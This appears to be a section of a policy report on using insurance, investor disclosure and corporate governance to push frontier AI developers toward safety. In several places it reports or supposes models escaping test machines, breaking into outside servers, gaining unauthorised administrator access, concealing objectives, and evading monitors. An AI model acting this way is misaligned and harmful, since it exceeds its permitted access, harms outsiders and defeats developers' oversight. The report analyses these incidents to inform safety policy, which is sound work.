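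Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people who are not customers. Customers can switch to another product if one is dangerous, which gives its maker some reason to be careful, but other people have no such influence. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a milder version of that scenario.

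He cites pollution studies that give his view some support. In these studies, insurance made companies less careful about small, frequent pollution, or only slightly more careful, but reduced large spills and leaks. In one, Yin, Kunreuther and White studied a state that closed its clean-up fund, which had charged careful and careless owners of underground fuel tanks alike, and left them to buy private insurance. They found that costly leaks then became more than 20 per cent less common.

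Frontier AI meets some of the conditions under which insurers work hard to prevent losses. Insurers put more effort into a few big clients than into thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialist insurers prevent losses better than general ones. Mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, do it best because the owners keep the savings from every accident they avoid. A single dominant insurer has more reason to pay for research, since competitors cannot use the results to undercut it.

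Other conditions make AI hard to insure. The technology changes quickly, the law on it is unsettled, and insurers have almost no record of losses from which to calculate a price. In a new market, insurers usually sell small policies and learn about the risk from the claims. They cannot safely learn about catastrophes this way, so they tend to exclude them from coverage.

Insurers can also reduce what they pay without reducing harm, by helping a client destroy evidence or argue its way out of liability. Trout considers this the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail. Under negligence law, industry custom helps define reasonable care, so an insurer that covers every developer has an interest in bringing the worst ones up to the usual standard, but much less interest in raising that standard. For example, if no developer isolates its test machines, a dominant insurer might prefer that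 none start. Trout therefore favours strict liability, which does not depend on the industry's standard.

He concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but only if the government intervenes. This conclusion is less convenient for his employer than it might appear, because his preferred scheme would give the biggest policies to a mutual insurer owned by the developers.

### Nuclear power

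Nuclear power is the best precedent for insuring a rare disaster. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only part of the potential damage from a reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Operators of large plants had to buy all the private cover available, then $60 million. The government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped liability for any one accident at the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced the government's share with a charge on the operators.

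Each large nuclear plant site now carries $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to worry about how well the others run their plants.

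ANI uses nearly every method available to an insurer. According to Trout, it employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on its inspection rating. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures their property, and an institute whose engineers inspect one another's plants. The mutual requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums.

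It is hard to say how much safer the insurers made the reactors, because a federal agency has also licensed and inspected the plants throughout and could close one without its insurer's agreement. ANI's predecessors had been insuring reactors for 22 years when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and the operators' own inspections began only after it. Insurance probably helped a strict regulator do its job. Frontier AI has no such regulator, so copying the insurance alone might achieve much less.

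The liability limit made private insurance possible because insurers knew the most they could lose. But an operator owes nothing for damage above the limit, so the law gives it no more financial reason to prevent a $200 billion accident than a $16 billion one.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer match for AI in some respects, because the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt, but it is also a more discouraging precedent. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses it to argue against relying on insurers to make AI safe.

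Part of their argument is that cyber insurers struggle to judge how secure a particular company is, and so base prices largely on things they can easily verify, such as its size and industry. A hospital that improves its security may therefore save very little on its premium.

Insurers have also helped clients hide what went wrong. After a breach, an insurer often provides a lawyer to run the investigation, because communications with a lawyer may be protected from disclosure in court. In research based on more than 60 interviews, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that these lawyers sometimes tell the technical investigators not to write a report. This protects the client in court, but it leaves the insurer with less evidence about which precautions work, and the client's engineers may not learn how to prevent the next attack. An AI developer investigating an escaped model could easily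 get the same advice.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have at least priced the risk well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic, and then returned to normal. These figures show that insurers can protect themselves, but are little help in judging whether clients became safer, since an insurer can also keep its losses down by raising prices and excluding disasters from coverage, as cyber insurers do.

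Insurers' one fairly clear success is multi-factor authentication, a login system that asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard. They could ask whether a company used it and refuse cover if it did not, without needing to calculate how much it reduced the risk.

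Insurers could treat some catastrophic-risk practices the same way. An insurer could ask whether the machines used for hacking tests have any route to the internet, and an engineer could check the answer in a day or two. The insurer would find it much harder to judge whether a monitoring system would notice an agent that was trying to avoid it, and a lazy insurer might simply accept the developer's assurance. Even so, asking OpenAI just the question about test machines would have been worthwhile in June 2026.

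### How the insurance market has responded to AI

Most policies written before 2025 did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered it. Insurers call this "silent AI". They faced silent cyber risk in the 2010s, when old policies turned out to cover attacks they had not priced in, and many have decided to exclude AI to avoid a repeat.

In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Its form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and claims such as defamation from a general liability policy if they arise out of generative AI. Another form, CG 40 48, removes cover only for claims such as defamation. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked state regulators in 2025 to approve exclusions of their own. Berkley's applied to almost any use or development of AI, which would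 leave a frontier developer with very little cover. AIG told the *Financial Times* that it had no immediate plans to use its version.

By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI damage, according to a report in The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers were still preparing further exclusions in August, according to Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). In *Arising Out of AI?* (2026), Lyons expects disputes over the new wording. A lawyer could argue that almost any office accident "arises out of" AI if a chatbot helped draft the instructions.

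A smaller group of companies sells cover specifically for AI. A post from the Institute for Law & AI lists AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the start-ups, alongside a few established specialist insurers. Their policy limits are typically between $2 million and $50 million.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products. Fourteen expressly offered AI cover, six were older kinds of policy that might cover AI unintentionally, and six were exclusions. Three people separately marked each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, unclear, excluded or not addressed, then settled disagreements by discussion. They worked from public material and counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, so their count is an upper limit on publicly visible express cover, and an actual contract might pay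 for less.

They found that insurers were specializing in different types of AI risk. Munich Re mostly offers cover for models whose performance declines over time, Armilla for false answers, and Coalition for deepfake fraud. These are risks to businesses that use AI. Such a policy gives a business some reason to choose a reliable model, but it gives the insurer little reason to ask how the developer protects the model's weights.

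The risk that Leung and colleagues consider truly new is that thousands of businesses depend on the same few models. Insurance normally works because clients have accidents at different times. If one model fails everywhere on the same day, all the claims arrive together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has called this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". It ought to make insurers very interested in how developers test their models, but so far many insurers have preferred to exclude the risk from their policies.

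CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal", reasoning that many businesses will not do what they cannot insure. That may be true of a hospital or an accountancy firm, but a frontier developer can more easily operate without insurance, and an insurer that has withdrawn cannot inspect anything. One benefit is that a rich developer without insurance pays for its own accidents, so it has no moral hazard.

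Exclusions could also push costs back towards developers through their customers. A bank that cannot insure its AI tools may insist that the developer promise to cover its losses. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed promises of this kind with no upper limit. Such promises give developers more reason to prevent the losses they cover, but a contract with a bank doesn't protect outsiders, such as someone whose server the model breaks into.

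### What cover OpenAI and Anthropic have

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had worked with Aon to obtain up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people familiar with the policy. Another person said the figure was significantly lower (Insurance Journal, 2025). They all agreed that the cover fell far short of what the company could lose in lawsuits. Kalinich said that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for the companies that provide models.

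The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* reports that insurers had refused to provide comprehensive cover for AI risks. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. It had also discussed forming a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can organise a company's savings and give it access to other insurers, but it does not bring in an outsider with money at stake, and its staff would have to ask their own parent company to delay a product.

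Anthropic was paying part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with its own money because its insurance did not fully cover it. In October 2026 it told prospective shareholders that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warned that a catastrophe could be too big for the whole insurance industry, and mentioned a possible lack of expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic disclosed rising costs for insuring its directors as well, but that insurance mainly covers shareholder claims.

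| Amount | What it would pay for or measure |
| --- | --- |
| $2 million to $50 million | Typical limits of specialist AI policies |
| Up to $300 million, disputed | OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks in 2025 |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| About $16 billion | Pooled cover for one American nuclear accident |
| About $20 billion | The most insurance one company can buy, on Trout's estimate |
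| About $131 billion | Money Anthropic had on hand in October 2026 |
| About $1.1 trillion | Capital behind all American property and casualty insurance |
| $10 trillion | The hypothetical catastrophe used earlier |

OpenAI's reported insurance cover is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that California's law treats as catastrophic, and 0.003 per cent of $10 trillion. No insurer stands to lose enough from an AI catastrophe to spend much on preventing one.

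*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so much of the cash is already committed. Even so, a company with that much money can easily do without a $300 million policy. If the insurer demanded a two-month delay to a release, the developer would lose far more by agreeing than by cancelling the policy. Insurers would have more influence over a developer whose business customers required it to carry insurance. Trout notes that large clients usually do require general liability and cyber cover, but these ordinary policies rarely involve questions about dangerous capabilities.

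### Whether an underwriter has required safety work

The accounts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's insurance mention limits, refusals and self-insurance, but no underwriter making cover depend on dangerous-capability tests, containment, protection of model weights or any other practice for reducing catastrophic risk. Insurance contracts are confidential, so such conditions could exist without public knowledge. But when Trout, who works in the business, wanted an example of an insurer imposing a safety condition on an AI company, he had to imagine one. His example was a requirement to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for a model in something it reads.

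The closest example in practice is AIUC's own business, which ties its insurance to an audit against a standard it wrote for AI agents. This is a real safety requirement, but it is aimed mainly at companies that build products on frontier models.

AIUC's founders are well placed to understand catastrophic risk. According to Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Rajiv Dattani serves on the board of METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic and serves on the board of the Center for AI Safety. They compare their plans to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. Homeowners wanted fire insurance, but frontier developers have shown little sign of wanting an insurer that can inspect them, and AIUC, a start-up selling $50 million policies, cannot force them to accept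 one.

### Compulsory catastrophe insurance

Trout therefore wants a law that makes the few most advanced developers buy insurance against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy would have to cover failures of critical infrastructure and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, which ordinary policies almost always exclude. The insurer would need a strong financial rating and could not be the developer's own captive insurer.

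He contrasts this with a law that requires many kinds of AI companies to carry, say, $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude disasters if they could, and spend little on inspecting each client. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives. Such a law would do very little about catastrophic risk, though it might look tougher because it applied to more companies.

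Nobody sells the insurance that the narrow law would require. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He proposes encouraging the developers to form a mutual insurer, with the threat that if they refuse, the state will make insurance companies cover the risk jointly, as the nuclear insurers did, at a higher price to the developers.

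A mutual insurer would make each developer pay for the others' accidents. If the six companies that signed the White House accord shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would owe about $333 million. Meta would have reason to ask how OpenAI isolates its test machines, and the mutual's inspectors would have a contractual right to check that isolation. Members could lend engineers to the mutual, which would help with the shortage of outsiders who understand frontier models. They could also share the cost of safety research that none would pay for alone.

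Premiums alone would give a developer little reason to take precautions. The hypothetical developer with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe would pass only $2 million a year of expected loss to the mutual, because the policy pays no more than $2 billion. Insurers would charge much more than that for a risk they do not understand, but even if the premium were $200 million, halving it would save the developer only $100 million a year. The better containment and outside review in that example would cost $1 billion. The mutual would therefore have to rely mostly on refusing cover to a developer that skipped those precautions. Because the law would forbid the developer to operate without cover, a refusal would be almost as powerful as a regulator's order.

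Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against human extinction. He argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should help prevent the largest ones. This is plausible for an escaped model but less so for dangers that give no earlier warning. For disasters too large for any insurer to cover, he has suggested elsewhere that the government could charge developers a premium and spend the money on safety.

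Schwarcz and Wolff's main objection is that insurers cannot tell a safe developer from a dangerous one well enough to charge them different prices. Trout largely concedes this but answers that an insurer can require a precaution without knowing exactly how much risk it removes. Trout's second answer is that an insurer can charge more to a company that runs more models for more people, which would at least discourage reckless expansion. Both answers are reasonable, but charging by scale does not reward a developer for containment.

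A mutual is also owned by the companies it is supposed to discipline. In a mutual with only six members, two or three large ones could push for weak conditions, and negligence law would give all six a reason to keep the industry's standard low. Members of the nuclear mutual had similar incentives, but a federal regulator could step in if the mutual was too lenient. A law on AI insurance would need someone outside the industry to approve the conditions of cover, or at least publish them.

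Some critics fear that insurers would lobby for less liability, or that lawmakers would leave AI safety to insurers and never build a competent public agency. Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced American tort reforms. He is more cautious about whether insurance would crowd out regulation, but he points out that insurers sometimes test a precaution before the government makes it compulsory, as with airbags.

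AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds as another source of cover. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose their money if a defined disaster happened. This could raise more than insurers alone can provide, and investors would presumably charge a careless developer more. However, defining the disaster would be difficult, and bondholders would not normally send engineers to inspect a test network.

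All these schemes work only if someone can make the developer pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance probably won't work without liability. If courts hold that Hugging Face's loss was purely financial and therefore not recoverable in negligence, a liability insurer would owe nothing for the break-in and would have no reason to try to prevent the next one. A federal liability shield would have the same effect on a much larger scale.

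Compulsory insurance also needs legislation, so unlike an ordinary lawsuit, it cannot replace a statute. That legislation could come from the states rather than Congress, since states regulate most insurance and already make drivers buy it. California could require catastrophe cover from any frontier developer that does business there, but such a law would be much more exposed to federal preemption than ordinary negligence law.

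## Investors, risk disclosure and shareholder pressure

A developer with $131 billion in cash can do without an insurer, but most of that money came from investors, who could set conditions. American law also requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell buyers about the risks. Both pressures began to apply more fully to frontier AI on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares started trading on the Nasdaq. Investors paid about $81 billion at $83 a share, the price Anthropic (2026) announced the day before. About $79 billion of that, before fees, was for shares sold by the company itself.

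### What a company must tell investors

A company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public (an initial public offering, or IPO). The statement lists risk factors, the main things that could make the investment go badly. The SEC does not vouch for the statement, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes clear. After listing, the company publishes annual and quarterly reports and must promptly disclose certain events.

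Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement if it is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know the truth. The rules are strictest for the registration statement, where buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them and can claim the difference between what they paid and what the shares are worth when they sue. If a false statement in Anthropic's filing came to light and the shares fell from $83 to $53, the buyers' maximum claim would be about $29 billion, almost 20 times the company's copyright settlement. For statements made later, investors usually have to prove that the company lied or was reckless.

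The materiality test is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because an accident that alarms a safety researcher may barely affect profits. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used computing time worth perhaps $7 million, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). That would be 0.04 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. A near miss that costs even less could be immaterial to shareholders but still be the best available warning of a disaster.

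Public companies must report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data. If a developer's model breaks into someone else's server, the rule may not apply, and no other item on the SEC's list of reportable events is designed for an escaped model.

### How a warning can protect a company

Suppose a developer runs its hacking tests on machines connected to the internet. At almost no cost, its lawyers add a paragraph to the annual report warning that containment may fail and that a model could harm outsiders, but the company keeps the machines online. A model then escapes and the shares fall by a third. When investors sue, the company replies that it had disclosed the risk.

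A 1995 federal statute protects predictions that come with meaningful warnings. It does not cover IPOs, but courts apply a similar judge-made doctrine to them. Companies therefore have good reason to warn about everything. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Warning investors about a risk protects a company much less if the risk has already materialised. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed user data on its social network, Google+, and kept quiet about it. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the investors' suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. After that ruling, a developer whose models have already broken out of their tests would be unwise to tell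 investors only that this could happen.

Judges usually dismiss suits over vague claims, such as a company's "commitment to safety", because no sensible investor relies on them. They are less likely to dismiss suits over specific claims. The coal company Massey Energy had boasted about its safety record before an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. Its investors sued and settled for $265 million. In 2022 Boeing paid the SEC $200 million over misleading assurances about the 737 MAX after two crashes.

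A developer that falsely states that all its hacking tests run on isolated machines could face the same kind of legal claim. Most early AI cases, however, were about companies exaggerating what a product could do. In 2024, for example, two investment firms paid the SEC a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI.

Securities law encourages developers to describe their safety work accurately, but a developer can stay accurate by promising very little. California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem because investors, too, can compare a developer's conduct with its published safety framework.

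### What the developers have disclosed

In an unusually frank filing, Anthropic acknowledges that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also tells investors that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) could undermine that work. It adds that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure.

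The filing also covers the four intrusions by Anthropic's models during hacking tests. Mills recounts one in which a model found a password, gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

An amendment on 2 November came closer to an early warning. In it, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that ties safeguards to what its models can do (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The threshold is for AI dramatically accelerating progress. In another passage, the company admits that it may not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred" (Carpenter,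 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*). Regulators and rivals can read these statements too, so the disclosure may be useful even if shareholders ignore it.

Mowshowitz is less impressed by the filing, which he thinks plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing treats harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He proposes an additional public risk statement that would disclose who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Accounting rules do not make up for these omissions, because they require a total for research and development spending but no separate figure for safety research.

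Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The nonprofits trying to block frontier AI development quoted the filing against the company before its shares began trading.

The big listed companies have disclosed less about catastrophic risks. In their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta discussed AI mainly as a source of harmful content, lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Each earns most of its money from businesses other than AI, so a failed AI test is less likely to be material to its shareholders than to Anthropic's.

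OpenAI announced a confidential IPO filing in June 2026 and does not appear to have made it public by early December. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks* and other press reports, OpenAI gave private investors a list of risks in early 2026 that covered its dependence on Microsoft, computing commitments of roughly $665 billion through 2030, litigation with xAI and its own corporate structure. A coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose each of its governance risks. In a July commentary in Fortune (2026), the coalition also criticised the SEC for proposing lighter disclosure requirements for higher-valued IPOs.

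### Whether disclosure changes conduct

The most encouraging evidence comes from mining. A 2010 federal law made listed companies include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports, although these records were already on a government website. Christensen and colleagues found in 2017 that violations then fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, while productivity dropped by about 1 per cent. Downar and colleagues found in 2021 that British listed companies cut their greenhouse-gas emissions by about 8 per cent, relative to comparable firms, after they had to report them. In both cases readers could compare companies' numbers, which they cannot do with a 69,800-word list of possible risks.

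Evidence from cyberattacks suggests that companies learn more from incidents than from warnings. Kamiya and colleagues found in 2021 that companies lost roughly 1 per cent of their market value after attacks that exposed customers' financial data. Their boards then tended to cut chief executives' bonuses and give more attention to risk.

A useful rule for AI developers would copy the mining law. It could require them to report each quarter how many times a model had reached a system it was not supposed to enter, and how long staff took to notice. OpenAI would have had to report that its staff took at least a week to notice in July. Investors might not care much, but executives would be embarrassed to report the longest delay in the industry.

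The SEC could require companies to disclose AI risks without a new statute, but such rules are not very durable. It adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024 and stopped defending them in court a year later, after a change of administration. The laws against misleading investors are much harder to remove. They date from 1933 and 1934, and shareholders can enforce them without the SEC's help.

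### Who inside a developer can stop a release

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company are supposed to work for its shareholders' benefit, though courts give them wide discretion over how. OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This status allows directors to give up profit to delay a dangerous model but doesn't require them to.

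Anthropic and OpenAI have both added bodies that could insist on one. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company.

| Who | Power | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | One of the four seats needs further approval |
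| Anthropic's seven founders | Hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, which decides the other three seats | Cannot choose the Trust's directors by that vote |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether a risk assessment is adequate | In some cases the board and the Trust must also approve |
| OpenAI's Foundation | Appoints and removes every director of the business | Many of its directors also sit on the business's board |
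| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own thresholds | Has to be willing to overrule the chief executive |

The Trust's power is indirect. If Anthropic's safety staff wanted to hold a model back for a month and the chief executive refused, the trustees could not order the delay themselves. They could replace the directors they appoint, and the new majority could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit rule giving the board the final say over releases (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

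One useful part of Anthropic's policy is that both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). This matters because a company in a race would be more tempted to use that excuse than any other.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) records that in early October 2026 the Trust had filled only three of its four board seats. The board was therefore split three to three between the Trust's directors and the others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken any tie. The Trust's three directors, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, had made their careers in business. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good-governance body more than a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees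 together can overrule it. *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes both the Trust and the board as weak and open to investors' influence.

OpenAI's committee looks stronger on paper. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general includes its power to halt a release, so an outside official has a reason to complain if the company ignores that power. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, to keep some distance from the business. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and can observe meetings of the business's board without voting. But Sam Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model. The Foundation also owns 26 per cent of the business, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

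OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the dismissal last. After the board removed him on 17 November 2023, investors objected and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Many of those employees expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, but a board that wanted to stop a release for safety reasons would face the same investors and employees.

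### Who can enforce the public purpose

Shareholders who own 2 per cent of a listed public benefit corporation's shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, can sue its directors for failing to balance the company's interests. At the IPO price, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough, which a small pension fund could afford. Winning is much harder, because a court will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal conflict of interest. People harmed by the company cannot bring this claim unless they also own enough shares.

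The Trust agreement is harder for outsiders to enforce. Sharma explains that an investor or group needs 10 per cent of a defined class of votes, excluding the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. They must have held that stake for at least a year and keep it until the case ends. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company could be worth more than $1 trillion. If the shares that count were worth that much, the group would need $100 billion of stock. Investors who first bought shares in the IPO could not sue on this basis before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can also enforce the agreement, but it is supposed to keep those same parties in balance.

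Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures on this subject describe effort more than results.

The directors' duty of oversight, which applies to every Delaware company, is a more promising tool. Directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith attempt to monitor a danger central to the business. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf, and a judge let the case go ahead in 2021 because the board had no proper system for hearing about aircraft safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsman for employees' concerns and a director with aviation safety experience.

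Containing its own models is arguably as central to a frontier developer's business as building safe aircraft is to Boeing's. A careful board would therefore ask for regular reports on escaped models and record how it responded. Directors can meet this duty with a reasonable reporting system that still misses things, so the duty supports monitoring and outside review more than it supports a costly delay. But a board that never asks for safety reports is in a worse legal position than one that asks and sometimes makes the wrong decision.

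### Shareholder votes

Shareholders who own as little as $25,000 of stock for a year can usually put a proposal to the company's annual meeting. The vote is normally advisory, but a large one embarrasses management. These were some of the main votes on AI in 2024:

| Company | What the proposal asked for | Approximate support | Votes held by controlling founders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netflix | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 43% | None |
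| Apple | A similar report | 38% | None |
| Microsoft | A report on how it obtains training data | 36% | None |
| Alphabet | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% | About 51% |
| Meta | A similar report on misinformation | 17% | About 61% |

Founders' voting power explains most of the difference in support. If Mark Zuckerberg cast his 61 per cent of the votes against the Meta proposal, at least 43 per cent of the other votes must have favoured it, the same as at Netflix. At Alphabet the equivalent figure is about 37 per cent. Anthropic's founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes, so they could defeat a proposal even if every outside shareholder supported it. The large business partners that hold the company's Class N shares generally cannot vote.

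None of these proposals asked a company to isolate its hacking tests or protect its model weights. Investors could propose that, but the SEC has made it easier for companies to keep proposals off the ballot. In February 2025 its staff withdrew guidance that had favoured proposals on important social issues. In November 2025 they said they would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for excluding proposals for the season running to September 2026. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has also questioned whether Delaware law gives shareholders any right to make advisory proposals. Shareholder votes are therefore one of the least durable pressures on developers, and they were already weak at founder-controlled companies.

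### Whether investors reward or punish safety

OpenAI and Anthropic were both private during the July break-in, so no share price shows how investors reacted. Anthropic's IPO is a rough substitute. Buyers had read about the risk of extinction, the four intrusions and the threshold that the company might soon cross. On 17 November the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. A day later investors bought 980 million at $83, raising about 26 per cent more than the top of the original plan would have. The warnings clearly did not keep these investors away, though they might have paid even more for a safer company.

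Investors also tolerated some expensive restraint. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August but that an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned in its filing that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection. The federal government, a customer, penalized Anthropic for refusing, but investors still bought its shares.

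OpenAI has more reason to worry about investors before its IPO. Forlini expects the company's handling of the break-in to affect the initial share price. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a 1 per cent fall would erase $10 billion, more than 1,000 times the likely cost of the investigation. In August an OpenAI security engineer, Michael Dalton, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", and it had scanned more than 7 billion logs. The coming IPO may have helped justify that effort, though possible criminal liability and public anger also gave the company reasons to make it.

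Investors press a company hardest just before it sells shares, and they focus on the issues they have heard about. OpenAI's finance chief, quoted in another Fortune (2026) report, described being public as a time when "people are checking your balance sheet", though few of those people will examine the networks a company uses for testing.

The financial pressure to release models on time is more constant. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. If a 90-day delay had held revenue at the earlier level, the company would have lost $5.4 billion, almost a third of the quarter's total. It had enough cash to survive this easily, but its chief executive would have had to explain the shortfall. A long pause would be much harder to afford than a short one. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments at $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, and Mills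 notes that some require minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing one obligation could put the company in default on others.

Sharma therefore wants boards to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, and to decide in advance who can impose one and what happens to a manager who ignores it. Investors could make this a condition of funding, though no funding round is publicly known to have required it. When PitchBook analysts (2026) scored Anthropic's governance before the filing, they treated the Trust's survival as an open question alongside founder control, which suggests they wanted to know who would be in charge.

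Some critics think money has already weakened Anthropic's promises. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the Responsible Scaling Policy loosened through successive versions, each adopted at a higher valuation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones, and the rating group SaferAI cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The correlation is weak evidence because the valuation rose throughout, so any later change would have come at a higher one. The policy had also allowed for revision from the start if other developers did not make similar commitments. Mowshowitz interprets the 2026 filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, a position that fear of rivals could explain as well as shareholder pressure.

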